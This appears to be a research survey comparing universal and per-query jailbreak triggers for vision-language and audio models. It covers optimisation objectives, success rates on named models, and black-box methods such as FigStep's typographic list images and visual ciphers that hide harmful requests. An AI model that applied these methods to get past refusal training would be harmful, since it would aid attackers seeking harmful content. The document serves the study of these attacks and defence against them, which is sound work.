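# Universal and per-query jailbreak triggers in multimodal attacks: how to compare their success and cost

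## What makes a jailbreak trigger universal or per-query

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text, so attackers can use the image as well as the text. For example, an attacker can write the harmful request in plain words and attach a picture that gets the model to answer it. The adversarial part of the input, here the picture, is called the trigger. A universal trigger is one picture that an attacker makes once and attaches to many different requests. If the attacker has to make a new picture for each request, the trigger is per-query.

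The difference matters to defenders because anyone can copy a universal picture, so one skilled attacker can equip many unskilled ones. A per-query attacker has to make a new picture for each request, but can tailor it to that request.

### How a VLM takes in an image

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The encoder produces comparable lists from pixels. Most encoders cut the picture into small square patches and turn each patch into one such list.

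*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. The 256 vectors that remain are the visual tokens, and a linear projection, which is a matrix multiplication, brings each of them to the width of the language model's own embeddings. In LLaVA, the early open VLM of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a trained matrix $W$ turns image features into vectors with the same dimension as word embeddings. The language model then handles image and text vectors alike. Qwen 2.5 VL, for example, places the patch vectors in the context next to the text, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

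One remaining difference is that a word's embedding must be an entry in the vocabulary table, whereas a visual token can be any vector that some image produces.

### Refusal training, and why pixels are easier to adjust than words

A freshly pretrained language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard steps that follow pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then steers it towards outputs that human raters prefer and away from those they reject. After this training, the model is likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal.

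A model's refusal of a harmful request is only likely, and attackers try to lower that likelihood. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful output will continue without further pushing, so the attacker only has to make a compliant opening probable. Attackers usually measure how improbable that opening is with a loss, and they search for an input that lowers it.

With an image, that search can go in small steps. In the usual design the whole path from pixel to answer is differentiable, which means that an attacker who can see inside the model can compute, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would lower the loss. The attacker nudges all the pixels accordingly and repeats. Text allows no such nudge, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. When Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak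 Aligned Large Language Models*, ran both searches on the same objective, the text version took about 12 times as much computation. They also counted the options. An image that fills 32 token positions in the open model MiniGPT-4 has about $10^{362507}$ possible pixel settings, against at most $10^{128}$ combinations for 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. (That is a measure of the room to search, and doesn't tell us what fraction of the settings would jailbreak anything.)

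Some VLMs are built differently. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that rounds each image to 1,024 discrete tokens, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Rounding blocks the gradient, so they trained a small network to approximate it with a continuous function and used that network's gradients to search for jailbreak images.

Images also appeal to attackers because refusal training on text does not automatically cover them. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) hid requests in a cipher and gave it to Claude Haiku 4.5 either as pictures or as text. The picture version succeeded on 40.9% of requests, compared with 10.7% for the text version.

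### Access, judges and the success rate

An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and so usually makes the trigger on an open model, called a surrogate model, before trying it on the real target. Transferability is a trigger's success on a model other than the one it was made on.

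A person or model, called the judge, also has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful compliance. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, write the judge as a function $J(q, y)$, equal to 1 if the answer $y$ fulfils the harmful request $q$ and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that score 1. Judges differ a lot in strictness, so an ASR means little unless the judge is also reported. Carlini and colleagues looked for listed toxic words in the output. Azulay and colleagues had three language models grade every answer from 0 (refusal) to 3 (clear and usable compliance), took the majority grade, and counted only a 3 as a success.

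### The two designs as formulas

Let $M(x, q)$ be the model's answer to image $x$ and request $q$. Let $X$ be the set of images the attacker may use, and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ the requests. A per-query attack picks the best image for each request separately, so the highest ASR it can reach is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{per-query}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x \in X} J(q_i, M(x, q_i)).$$

A universal attack has to pick one image for the whole set:

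$$\text{ASR}_{\text{universal}} = \max_{x \in X} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, M(x, q_i)).$$

The formulas differ only in where the maximum stands, and that is enough to rank them. Take any image $x$. On each request it scores no better than the best image for that request, since $x$ is itself one of the candidates. Averaging over the requests, the ASR of $x$ used everywhere is at most the per-query ASR. This holds for every $x$, so it holds for the best one:

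$$\text{ASR}_{\text{universal}} \le \text{ASR}_{\text{per-query}}.$$

A per-query attacker can submit the universal image every time, so their best success rate is at least as high as the universal attacker's. The two rates are equal when a single image works on every request that any image works on. If the model samples its answers at random, the same argument holds with the probability of success in place of $J$.

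Here is a toy case with three requests and two candidate images, where 1 marks a success.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | ASR if used for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Image B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

Image A is the best universal choice, with a success rate of 67%. A per-query attacker who uses A for the first two requests and B for the third reaches 100%. If this attacker's search is poor and returns B for every request, the per-query score drops to 33%, below the universal score, even though the images haven't changed.

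### Why real searches break the order

Published results show something like that poor search. The table compares triggers made separately for each request with a single trigger tested on held-out requests, which played no part in making it. The first two rows come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which attacked a text-only model by adding a string of tokens to the request. The third comes from *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), and the last two cover two ways of imitating Chameleon's rounding step.

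| Source and model | Search | ASR, one trigger per request | ASR, one trigger for all (held-out requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, LLaMA-2 | AutoPrompt (text) | 45% | 35% |
| Zou and colleagues, LLaMA-2 | GCG (text) | 56% | 84% |
| Niu and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 | Image gradient | 77.5% | 92% |
| Rando and colleagues, Chameleon | Image gradient, "1-hot" | 71.3% | 51–54% |
| Rando and colleagues, Chameleon | Image gradient, "embedding" | 70.0% | 72.5% |

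Three of the five rows contradict the inequality, even though the universal trigger had the harder test. The last of these differs by only two requests. Rando and colleagues used the same 80 test requests for both designs, so the rates of 72.5% and 70.0% correspond to 58 and 56 requests. The gaps in the GCG and MiniGPT-4 rows are too large to dismiss as slight, though Zou and colleagues did not use an identical set of requests for both columns.

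The inequality is about the best trigger that exists, and no search is guaranteed to find it. One reason is that the search minimizes a loss without using the judge's verdicts. A trigger can closely fit the target opening for one request without making the model generally compliant, while a trigger that has to work on 25 requests at once may have to make the model more broadly compliant. Niu and colleagues similarly suggest that solving harmful requests jointly is easier than solving one alone because the requests resemble each other.

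The starting point matters too. Zou and colleagues add requests to the universal search one by one, and only once the current string works on the earlier ones, so the search never has to start from scratch on a new request, as a per-query search does. Per-query searches can miss a successful input, at least in text. Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which one was certain to exist, and the best text attacks of the time still failed to find it.

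When a universal trigger beats per-query triggers, I take that as evidence about the search, not about the per-query design. A per-query attacker could avoid this reversal by starting each search from the universal trigger and keeping it whenever the search finds nothing better. But an attacker who has only a weak search is better off with the universal trigger, so the measurements still matter.

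### Universal across what?

The term "universal" was applied to attacks on image classifiers before it was applied to jailbreaks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint pattern could make a classifier mislabel most of the photographs it was added to. Earlier attacks had solved a new optimisation problem for each photograph. Across six classifiers, the new patterns changed the label on 78% to 94% of photographs that had not been used to make them. The idea reached jailbreaks in mid-2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that a single image, made on MiniGPT-4, could get that model to follow a wide range of harmful instructions. Within weeks, Zou and colleagues presented a universal text suffix.

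The meaning of "universal" has changed. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that for classifiers it meant working across images, as opposed to across models. For jailbreaks it usually means working across requests. Niu and colleagues distinguish the two senses. When they could choose the whole image freely, one image succeeded on 92% of unseen requests to MiniGPT-4. When they used one faint perturbation that had to work across both requests and any carrier image the user supplied, success on unseen combinations ranged from 0% to 38%, depending on the category of harm. Both attacks are "universal", so a reader who sees only that word could misjudge the success rate by a factor of two or far more.

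Success across models is another separate property. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, worked with more than 40 open VLMs. Their images were universal across requests on the attacked models but had little or no effect on nearly all the others. Papers use these terms differently. Rando and colleagues use "transfer attack" for a single image tried on unseen requests to the *same* model, which is universality across requests, not transferability as defined above. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they also worked on other networks.

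### The reusable recipe

Some attacks fit neither design. FigStep, which renders the request as text inside a picture, needs a different picture for each request, so Cui and colleagues do not count it as universal. But a fixed procedure produces each picture without any search, and Cui and colleagues describe that procedure as independent of the model. The four attacks of Azulay and colleagues, including the picture cipher, also turn each new request into new images by a set procedure, without gradients. "Reusable recipe" is a better name for these attacks than "universal" or "per-query", because the same method applies to every request but produces a new input each time.

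In the notation above, a recipe is a function $g$ that assigns an image $g(q)$ to each request. A universal trigger is the special case in which $g$ returns the same image every time, and a perfect per-query attack always returns the best image available for the request. No recipe can beat the perfect attack if both draw on the same set $X$ of allowed inputs, but a recipe may do better or worse than a universal trigger. Azulay and colleagues also rewrite the request, replacing its harmful terms with placeholders, so their attack draws on a different $X$ from one that leaves the text alone, and the inequality doesn't apply to a comparison between the two.

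We can classify an attack by what the attacker must repeat for each new request. A universal trigger requires no further work, a per-query trigger requires the whole search again, and a recipe requires one more run of its procedure, which can be as simple as drawing some text. These categories can overlap. For their picture riddles, Azulay and colleagues tried every combination of candidate riddles for each request and reported the best result, so their recipe includes a small per-query search.

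## How one input is made to work on many requests

A universal attack searches for an image that raises the probability of a compliant answer, summed over a small training set of requests. This sum is easier to measure than the universal success rate, which the attacker can't optimize directly. The judge's 0-or-1 verdict doesn't show whether a failing image is getting closer to working, and the attacker has only a sample of the requests that people might later attach to the image. The attacker hopes the finished image also works on held-out requests.

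### The universal objective, term by term

The usual form of the objective is

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid x, q_i).$$

The requests $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are the training set. For each one, the attacker writes a target answer $a_i$, often a single sentence that agrees to help and repeats the request. The probability that the model produces this target word for word, given image $x$ and request $q_i$, is $p(a_i \mid x, q_i)$. The loss for that request is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The attacker searches $X$ for the image with the smallest total loss over all $m$ requests.

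Niu and colleagues use this objective with $m = 1$ for their per-query attack and $m = 25$ for their universal one.

A model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the tokens of the target:

$$\log p(a_i \mid x, q_i) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_{i,t} \mid a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,t-1}, x, q_i).$$

Each term measures how likely the next target token is given the earlier ones. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of each request's gradient, so changes that help most requests accumulate, while those that help one request and hurt another tend to cancel.

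The logarithm also steers the search towards images that work on every request. Suppose image A gives the targets of two requests probabilities of 99% and 10%, while image B gives both 50%. A has the higher average probability (54.5%), but its loss is 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31, against 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 for B. The search favours B because A's low probability on one request raises the loss more than its high probability on the other lowers it.

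### Why a few requests can stand in for many

Refusals and compliant answers usually differ within the first few words, and the compliant opening is nearly the same whatever the request. The image therefore doesn't have to contain any information about weapons or fraud, because the topic comes from the request and the knowledge from the model. The image may only have to change how the answer begins, since Carlini and colleagues found that the model tends to continue from there. Consistent with this, Niu and colleagues found that success rose as the affirmative targets became more likely.

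Qi and colleagues explain generalisation differently, by analogy with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by adjusting its input and leaving its parameters unchanged. A few examples can be enough, and the effect can match that of retraining the model. In an adversarial image, the pixels are the adjusted input and harmful text provides the examples. On this view, the image makes the model more harmful in general, and the opening words of its reply are only one effect of that change.

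The training examples have to be varied enough for the search to find a trigger that works on many requests. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested this on Qwen-Audio, a model that takes sound instead of images. Universal triggers made on five or ten examples reached at least 73% success on examples left out of the search. With one question instead of five, success on other questions fell to nearly 0%.

### Two ways to fail

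A universal image can overfit, working on the training requests but not on others. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an image-only attack on LLaVA-7B and at first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The attack scored 100% on the 25 training requests and 56% on held-out ones. On MiniGPT-v2, it scored 92% and 90%. Niu and colleagues' image for MiniGPT-4 scored slightly higher on held-out requests (92%) than on its training set (88%), though the training score comes from only 25 requests, of which 22 succeeded. How much a universal image overfits evidently depends on the model.

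The other danger is that the model neither refuses nor helps. When GPT-4 judged whether the LLaVA-7B answers carried out the request, the scores fell to 60% on the training requests and 46% on the held-out ones. On the other 40% of training requests, the model neither refused nor complied. The loss doesn't capture this because it measures only the probability of the target text, not what the model writes after it.

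Some published success rates count more than direct harmful answers. Niu and colleagues counted three types of success: a direct harmful answer, an answer that partly describes the image, and an answer that mostly repeats or rephrases the request. On InstructBLIP, which they attacked with images made on other models, the total success rate was 33%, but direct harmful answers accounted for only 6 of those 33 percentage points.

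### From a hateful corpus to a master key

The attack of Qi and colleagues, which later papers call VAJM, optimizes the image without using any requests. The search raises the probability of 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general when the model is given only the image and no text. The attacker adds a harmful request afterwards.

To test the image, the researchers paired it with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and judged them by hand. Success on instructions about violence and crime rose from 50.1% with an ordinary picture to 84.0%, and on disinformation from 48.9% to 91.1%, a gain of 42 points. The 66 sentences covered neither topic, so the image did more than teach the model to recite them. The attack also worked on a version of LLaVA whose language model had more refusal training. In that test the researchers measured toxicity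 instead of compliance, and the share of toxic text continuations rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

VAJM may make the model hateful without making it do what the user asked. In one case, a model asked for a computer virus instead ranted about humans as carriers of a virus. This problem can make the attack less effective than no attack. When Cui and colleagues rebuilt VAJM on the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, 1% of requests succeeded, compared with 18% of the same requests without the attack.

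Niu and colleagues' attack, ImgJP, includes requests in training and gives each its own affirmative target, so the image is optimized to work with a request instead of replacing it. They also turned their images into text by looking up the vocabulary words whose embeddings were closest to the image's vectors. A single string made this way worked on 30% to 34% of held-out requests to LLaMA-2, a text-only model. Trying 20 strings one after another raised the success rate to 93%. This is a different kind of universality, since the attacker reuses a set of 20 triggers and needs only one of them to work for each request.

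An attack that targets an affirmative answer can fail because the model may agree in its first sentence and then write something harmless. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model began as if to comply with a request for a message encouraging self-harm, then urged the reader to seek help. The paper's attack, the Universal Master Key (UMK), combines the two kinds of target. Like VAJM, it first adjusts an image, with no accompanying request, to make the model produce the 66 hateful sentences. It then adds a short text suffix and adjusts the image and suffix together so that the model answers 66 training requests affirmatively.

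The researchers compared the attacks on the same 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 and judged all the answers by hand. The first column of results covers 100 held-out instructions, mostly for dangerous or illegal acts. The other two columns cover Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions.

| Attack | Target | Held-out instructions | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
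| None | – | 37% | 57.3% | 33.3% |
| Text suffix only (GCG) | Affirmative answers | 50% | 57.3% | 40.0% |
| Image only (VAJM) | Hateful sentences | 64% | 85.3% | 60.0% |
| Image only | Affirmative answers | 83% | 84.0% | 6.7% |
| Image and suffix (UMK) | Both | 96% | 98.7% | 46.7% |

The last column shows how narrow a universal trigger can be. The image trained on affirmative answers did well on instructions like those in its training set, but in the hostility to humanity category it scored far lower than no attack. Wang and colleagues note that most items in that category are questions, whereas the training requests were commands. Although the trigger had generalised across topics, it did not generalise from commands to questions.

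Both of UMK's changes seem to help. The full attack reached 96%, compared with 89% for an image with both targets but no suffix, and 92% for an image and suffix with only the affirmative target. The second gap is four requests out of 100, so the case for the extra hateful stage is weak once the suffix is in place. When the researchers replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image, the model tended to repeat its agreement twice or stop straight after agreeing, and success on disinformation fell from 95.6% to 68.9%.

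### Varying the target, and alternating between image and text

A fixed target phrase can cause overfitting too. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) trained images on 100 harmless questions and 50 harmful ones. One version used the same short affirmative phrase as the target for every question. The other drew a target phrase at random from a list at each step, so that no single wording could dominate. They made a separate image for each of four models and tested the images on SafeBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

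| Model | No attack | One target phrase | Many target phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

On Phi, the single-phrase image succeeded less often than placing the affirmative phrase at the start of the model's answer with no adversarial image, which worked 40.1% of the time. The image may have made the model produce the phrase without making it more likely to continue with the requested answer.

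The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, was given only the answer, not the request, so it could count an unsafe answer to the wrong question as a success. Rahmatullaev and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with a stricter procedure in which several models deliberate. On Phi, where varied phrases helped most, the success rate in that comparison was 16.1% according to Llama Guard and 3.8% according to the stricter procedure. On the other three models, Llama Guard gave the lower figure.

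*Align is not Enough* reports that an image and a text suffix made separately and then combined worked better than either one alone, but still often failed on other models. Its joint attack alternates between improving the image with the suffix held fixed and improving the suffix with the image held fixed, so that each can make up for what the other lacks. With GPT-4 as judge, the pair succeeded on 80% of held-out requests to LLaVA-7B and 85% of those to MiniGPT-v2. A text suffix twice as long, with no image, succeeded on 75% and 77%.

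On LLaVA-7B, the image contributed more than the suffix. Success under the GPT-4 judge fell from 80% to 10% without the image, but only to 70% without the suffix. When the researchers moved these triggers to MiniGPT-v2, the image alone avoided a refusal phrase on 90% of requests, but GPT-4 counted only 15% as successes. With the image and suffix together, it counted 55%. *Align is not Enough* therefore supports using text alongside the image, at least for getting an answer that carries out the request rather than one that merely doesn't refuse.

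### UltraBreak: rewarding meaning instead of exact words

All of these attacks optimize for exact target tokens, which Cui and colleagues argue makes the search fragile. Their attack, UltraBreak (ICLR 2026), changes both the target and the image.

An invented example shows the problem with targeting exact words. The target word is "Sure", and the vocabulary contains only "Sure", "Certainly" and "Sorry". One image makes the model 98% likely to output "Sorry", and another makes it 98% likely to output "Certainly". If both leave "Sure" at 1%, both have a loss of 4.6, so the search does not favor the second image even though it has nearly succeeded.

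UltraBreak compares meanings, using the model's own word embeddings. At position $t$ of the answer it computes the average embedding of the next word, weighted by probability:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\, e_v,$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$ and $p_t(v)$ its probability. The loss at that position is $1 - \cos(\mu_t, c_t)$, where $c_t$ stands for the intended meaning and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point the same way. In the example, suppose the embeddings of "Sure", "Certainly" and "Sorry" are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.44) and (−1, 0), and $c_t$ is simply the embedding of "Sure". The first image then has a loss of about 2.0 and the second about 0.1. Words close in meaning to the target earn partial credit, so the loss falls gradually as the image improves, and there are fewer places where a slightly better image looks no better.

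Cui and colleagues plotted the loss around partly finished images. The plots had sharp jumps and scattered low points when the loss targeted exact words, but smoother regions with the low points close together when it targeted meanings. Each plot covers only two random directions out of the roughly 150,000 in which an image of that size can change, so it illustrates the idea more than it proves it. Their ablation is better evidence. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the model they made the image on, targeting exact words instead of meanings lowered the success rate from 81.6% to 72.4% on SafeBench and from 72.7% to 57.7% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

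Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a useful answer. UltraBreak's $c_t$ blends the current target word with later ones, so that the model may express the same meaning in different words. With fixed weights for the blend, the search tended towards answers that neither refused nor addressed the request. Cui and colleagues therefore give more weight to the later words that best match the model's current prediction. A setting controls how widely the weight spreads. With no spread, the model opened with the exact target word every time. With a moderate spread, it sometimes opened with "1", the start of a numbered list. With too much, its likeliest first token was a comma, which appears in the target sentence and is easy to produce but useless. Without the adaptive weights, success rates against Qwen2-VL-7B were 68.3% and 47.5% on the two benchmarks, lower than with exact words.

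### Why robustness to shifts and rotations produces letters

UltraBreak's other change is to randomly shift, rotate and resize the image on a blank background at each step of the search, before showing it to the model. The search minimises the average loss over these placements, so it favours patterns that still work when the image is moved, turned or resized.

This rules out images that depend on exactly which pixel values fall in which of the encoder's patches, as ordinary adversarial images can, because a small shift changes the values in each patch. The image has to use shapes that the encoder recognises at any position and size. VLMs learn to recognise letters this way because their training often includes reading text in pictures.

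The finished images fit this explanation. Without the constraints, the image looked like structureless noise. Random movement produced text-like patterns, and a further penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made them smoother and easier to recognise. Cui and colleagues argue that these patterns act as cues that many models share. Their ablation shows that the constraints matter, but it doesn't establish that the text-like patterns are the cause.

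Removing the constraints raised success on Qwen2-VL-7B from 81.6% to 89.8% on SafeBench but lowered it from 72.7% to 63.3% on AdvBench. The constraints mainly help on models other than the one the image was made on.

### The reusable object is often a pair

UltraBreak presents a single universal image but always pairs it with a fixed text template. The template rewrites each request as a request for steps and tells the model which phrase to begin with. The same template is used during the search for the image and during testing, so the image alone is only part of the attack. The template without the image succeeded on 16% of SafeBench requests to Qwen2-VL-7B, so most of the attack's success in that test depends on the image.

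| Attack | Training requests | What the attacker adds to each new request |
|---|---|---|
| VAJM | None (66 hateful sentences) | Image |
| ImgJP | 25 | Image |
| UMK | 66 | Image and text suffix |
| Rahmatullaev and colleagues | 150, of which 100 harmless | Image |
| *Align is not Enough* | 25 | Image and text suffix |
| UltraBreak | 5 per topic | Image and fixed instructions |

For three of the six, the universal trigger is an image and a piece of text. The image doesn't always depend entirely on that exact text. On a test of toxic text continuations, UMK's image without its suffix still raised the share of toxic outputs from 34% to 77%. UltraBreak's exact phrase doesn't seem to matter much either, since success on one model stayed between 66% and 72% with three different opening phrases. But Cui and colleagues changed the phrase during the search as well as at the test, so this result doesn't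 show whether a finished image would work with a phrase that wasn't used in the search.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls universal triggers "master keys" and considers them a stronger threat than triggers made for one input, because attackers can reuse them with little adaptation. Its category is broader than the one used here because it includes a method that transforms each harmful input. Cui and colleagues don't count that method as universal, and it is closer to a reusable procedure than to a universal trigger.

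### A universal trigger in sound

The same objective works on audio. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked SALMONN-7B, a model that takes sound and text, by adjusting a recording instead of a picture. They used Qi and colleagues' 66 hateful sentences as targets and included no request during the search. For the test, they collected 140 harmful prompts that the model refused without the attack, so unlike Qi and colleagues, they started from a baseline of zero.

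The best recordings succeeded on up to 65% of prompts about the groups named in the target sentences and had some success in other categories of harm. The researchers then made a one-second burst of noise meant to work when played before any recording. It succeeded on 28.3% of hateful prompts on average when played before a recording left out of the search. A burst optimised on all five recordings and played alone reached 40%. Unoptimised random noise reached 8%, so a small part of these rates may come from confusing the model with unfamiliar sound. The judge labelled answers as toxic or not, which is a looser test than checking whether they carried out the request.

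SALMONN contains a speech recogniser, so Gupta and colleagues could read its transcripts of the noise. It often transcribed the unconstrained recordings as hostile statements in the first person, although a human listener would hear no words. UltraBreak's images similarly contain text-like patterns. In both cases the search produced something like language, although nobody designed it to. The attack can also work without this effect. When the researchers limited the changes so that a listener wouldn't notice them, the transcripts stayed ordinary, but the recordings still succeeded on 7% to 40% of prompts.

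## How a separate input is made for each request

A per-query attacker starts from one request and builds an input around it, whereas a universal attacker finishes the trigger before knowing which requests it will be used with. The work for each request ranges from running a script that draws a few words on a blank picture to sending the model thousands of pictures before one succeeds. It therefore helps to sort these attacks by what the attacker does with a new request: draw it in a picture, disguise it, search for an input that works on it, or sample variants until one gets through.

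### Drawing the request as a picture

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest of these attacks. The attacker rephrases each request as the title of an unfinished list, draws it as plain text in a picture, and sends the picture with a fixed, harmless-sounding message asking the model to complete the list. Only the words in the picture change between requests, and the attacker needs only black-box access.

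To test whether the attack gets past refusal training, Gong and colleagues wrote the 500 questions of SafeBench and put them to six open VLMs. They read the answers themselves and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. FigStep's success rate averaged 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for the same questions typed as text.

The gain varied widely between models. One version of MiniGPT-4 already answered 83.4% of the typed questions, so FigStep added only 1.8 points. On CogVLM, another open VLM, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 87.0%. But CogVLM had mostly misunderstood the typed questions instead of refusing them, so much of that gain has little to do with safety training. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2, which has strict refusal training, is a fairer test. On the seven topics where it usually refused typed questions, the success rate rose from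 5.1% to 76.9%.

Gong and colleagues also took the attack apart, using 50 of the questions.

| What the model receives | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep's picture, no message | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| A picture of the original question, with a message asking for an answer | 0% | 26% | 4% |
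| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting the question in a picture achieved little unless the model also had a list to complete, and the list was much less effective when the whole prompt was typed.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) matched the picture to the subject of each request. They had noticed that LLaVA-1.5 usually refused a harmful question shown with an unrelated photograph, but often answered when the photograph showed the question's subject. Their explanation is that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that joins vision to language, which developers usually train without safety data.

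MM-SafetyBench takes the key phrase from each question and makes three pictures from it: an AI-generated image, the phrase in writing, and the two stacked together. The question then refers to the picture instead of using the phrase. The benchmark has 1,680 questions, which gives 5,040 pairs of questions and pictures.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average success rate was 41.0% for typed questions, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the written phrase and 72.1% with both. These averages include five categories of political and professional advice in which the model already answered 79% to 95% of typed questions. Without those categories, the averages are 11%, 16%, 55% and 56%. The written phrase accounts for nearly all of the increase, which fits poorly with the idea that a relevant picture is what matters. However, the generated picture may not show clearly enough what the question is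 about.

Newer models resist both methods unevenly. Azulay and colleagues reran them in 2026, allowing up to five attempts per request. FigStep succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% to Qwen3-VL-235B, but on no more than 11.3% to any of the other four models. The stacked pictures succeeded on 60.8% and 44.6% of requests to two Qwen models, 20.3% to Gemini 3 Flash, and at most 11.5% to any other model.

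A newer model isn't always safer, even from the same developer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJailbreak*, had no success at all with FigStep on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than Haiku 4.5. (The two tests used different requests and judges, and Haiku is a smaller class of model than Sonnet.)

### Disguising the request as a puzzle

FigStep leaves the harmful words readable in the picture, where a filter can find them. In the four attacks by Azulay and colleagues, the model has to infer the request. In the visual cipher, one picture pairs symbols with words and a second spells out the request in those symbols. Two other attacks replace a harmful object or phrase in a picture with a harmless one, so the model must infer the original from its surroundings. The fourth uses picture riddles whose answers are the missing words. All four include text instructing the model to solve the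 puzzle and then carry out the task.

The attacker needs only black-box access and encodes each new request in a new sentence, scene or riddle. The encoding helps because the model can't recognise the request as harmful until it has decoded it, and by then it may already be following the instruction to answer. Preliminary measurements inside open models fit this account. The replacement pictures weakened the internal signal associated with refusal, but the harmful concept was still detectable in the models' intermediate layers.

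The cipher results given earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5 count a request as a success if any of five encodings worked. With a single attempt, the success rates were 15.1% for pictures and 4.4% for text. The advantage of pictures over text on this model is also unusual. The next table gives the cipher's best-of-five results on all six models, along with the best-combination results for the riddles.

| Model | Cipher in pictures | Cipher in text | Riddles in pictures | Riddles in text |
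|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% | 52.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% | 29.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% | 38.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% | 15.1% | 6.3% | – |

On four of the six models, the two ciphers were within three points of each other, so the disguise mattered much more than the use of pictures. The riddles worked better in text on every model with results for both formats, including Haiku. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the picture riddles, which the models misunderstood more often.

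They also suggest that such attacks could become more potent as models get better at visual reasoning, because many failed attempts were misunderstood rather than refused. That is plausible, but better safety training can outweigh this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer of the two Gemini models, complied with 14.5% of requests hidden in the visual cipher, compared with 97.5% for the older one. It also complied with 45.6% of requests disguised by replacing objects and 48.6% of those disguised by replacing text. An attacker who can switch methods therefore has an advantage over one who uses only one, and an evaluator who tests only the cipher would badly underestimate the risk to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

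### Searching for an input that works on one request

Some attackers follow a recipe that produces an input without testing whether it works. Others use the model's responses to improve the input for one request. Niu and colleagues' single-request attack, for example, adjusts only the image, until one target answer becomes likely. Later attacks also change the text.

*Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes BAP, an attack that combines a universal image with per-query text. The attacker makes the image once, using white-box access to adjust it so that the model tends to agree to any request. For each request, a second language model analyzes the failed answer to find out why the attempt failed, then rewrites the text, up to five times.

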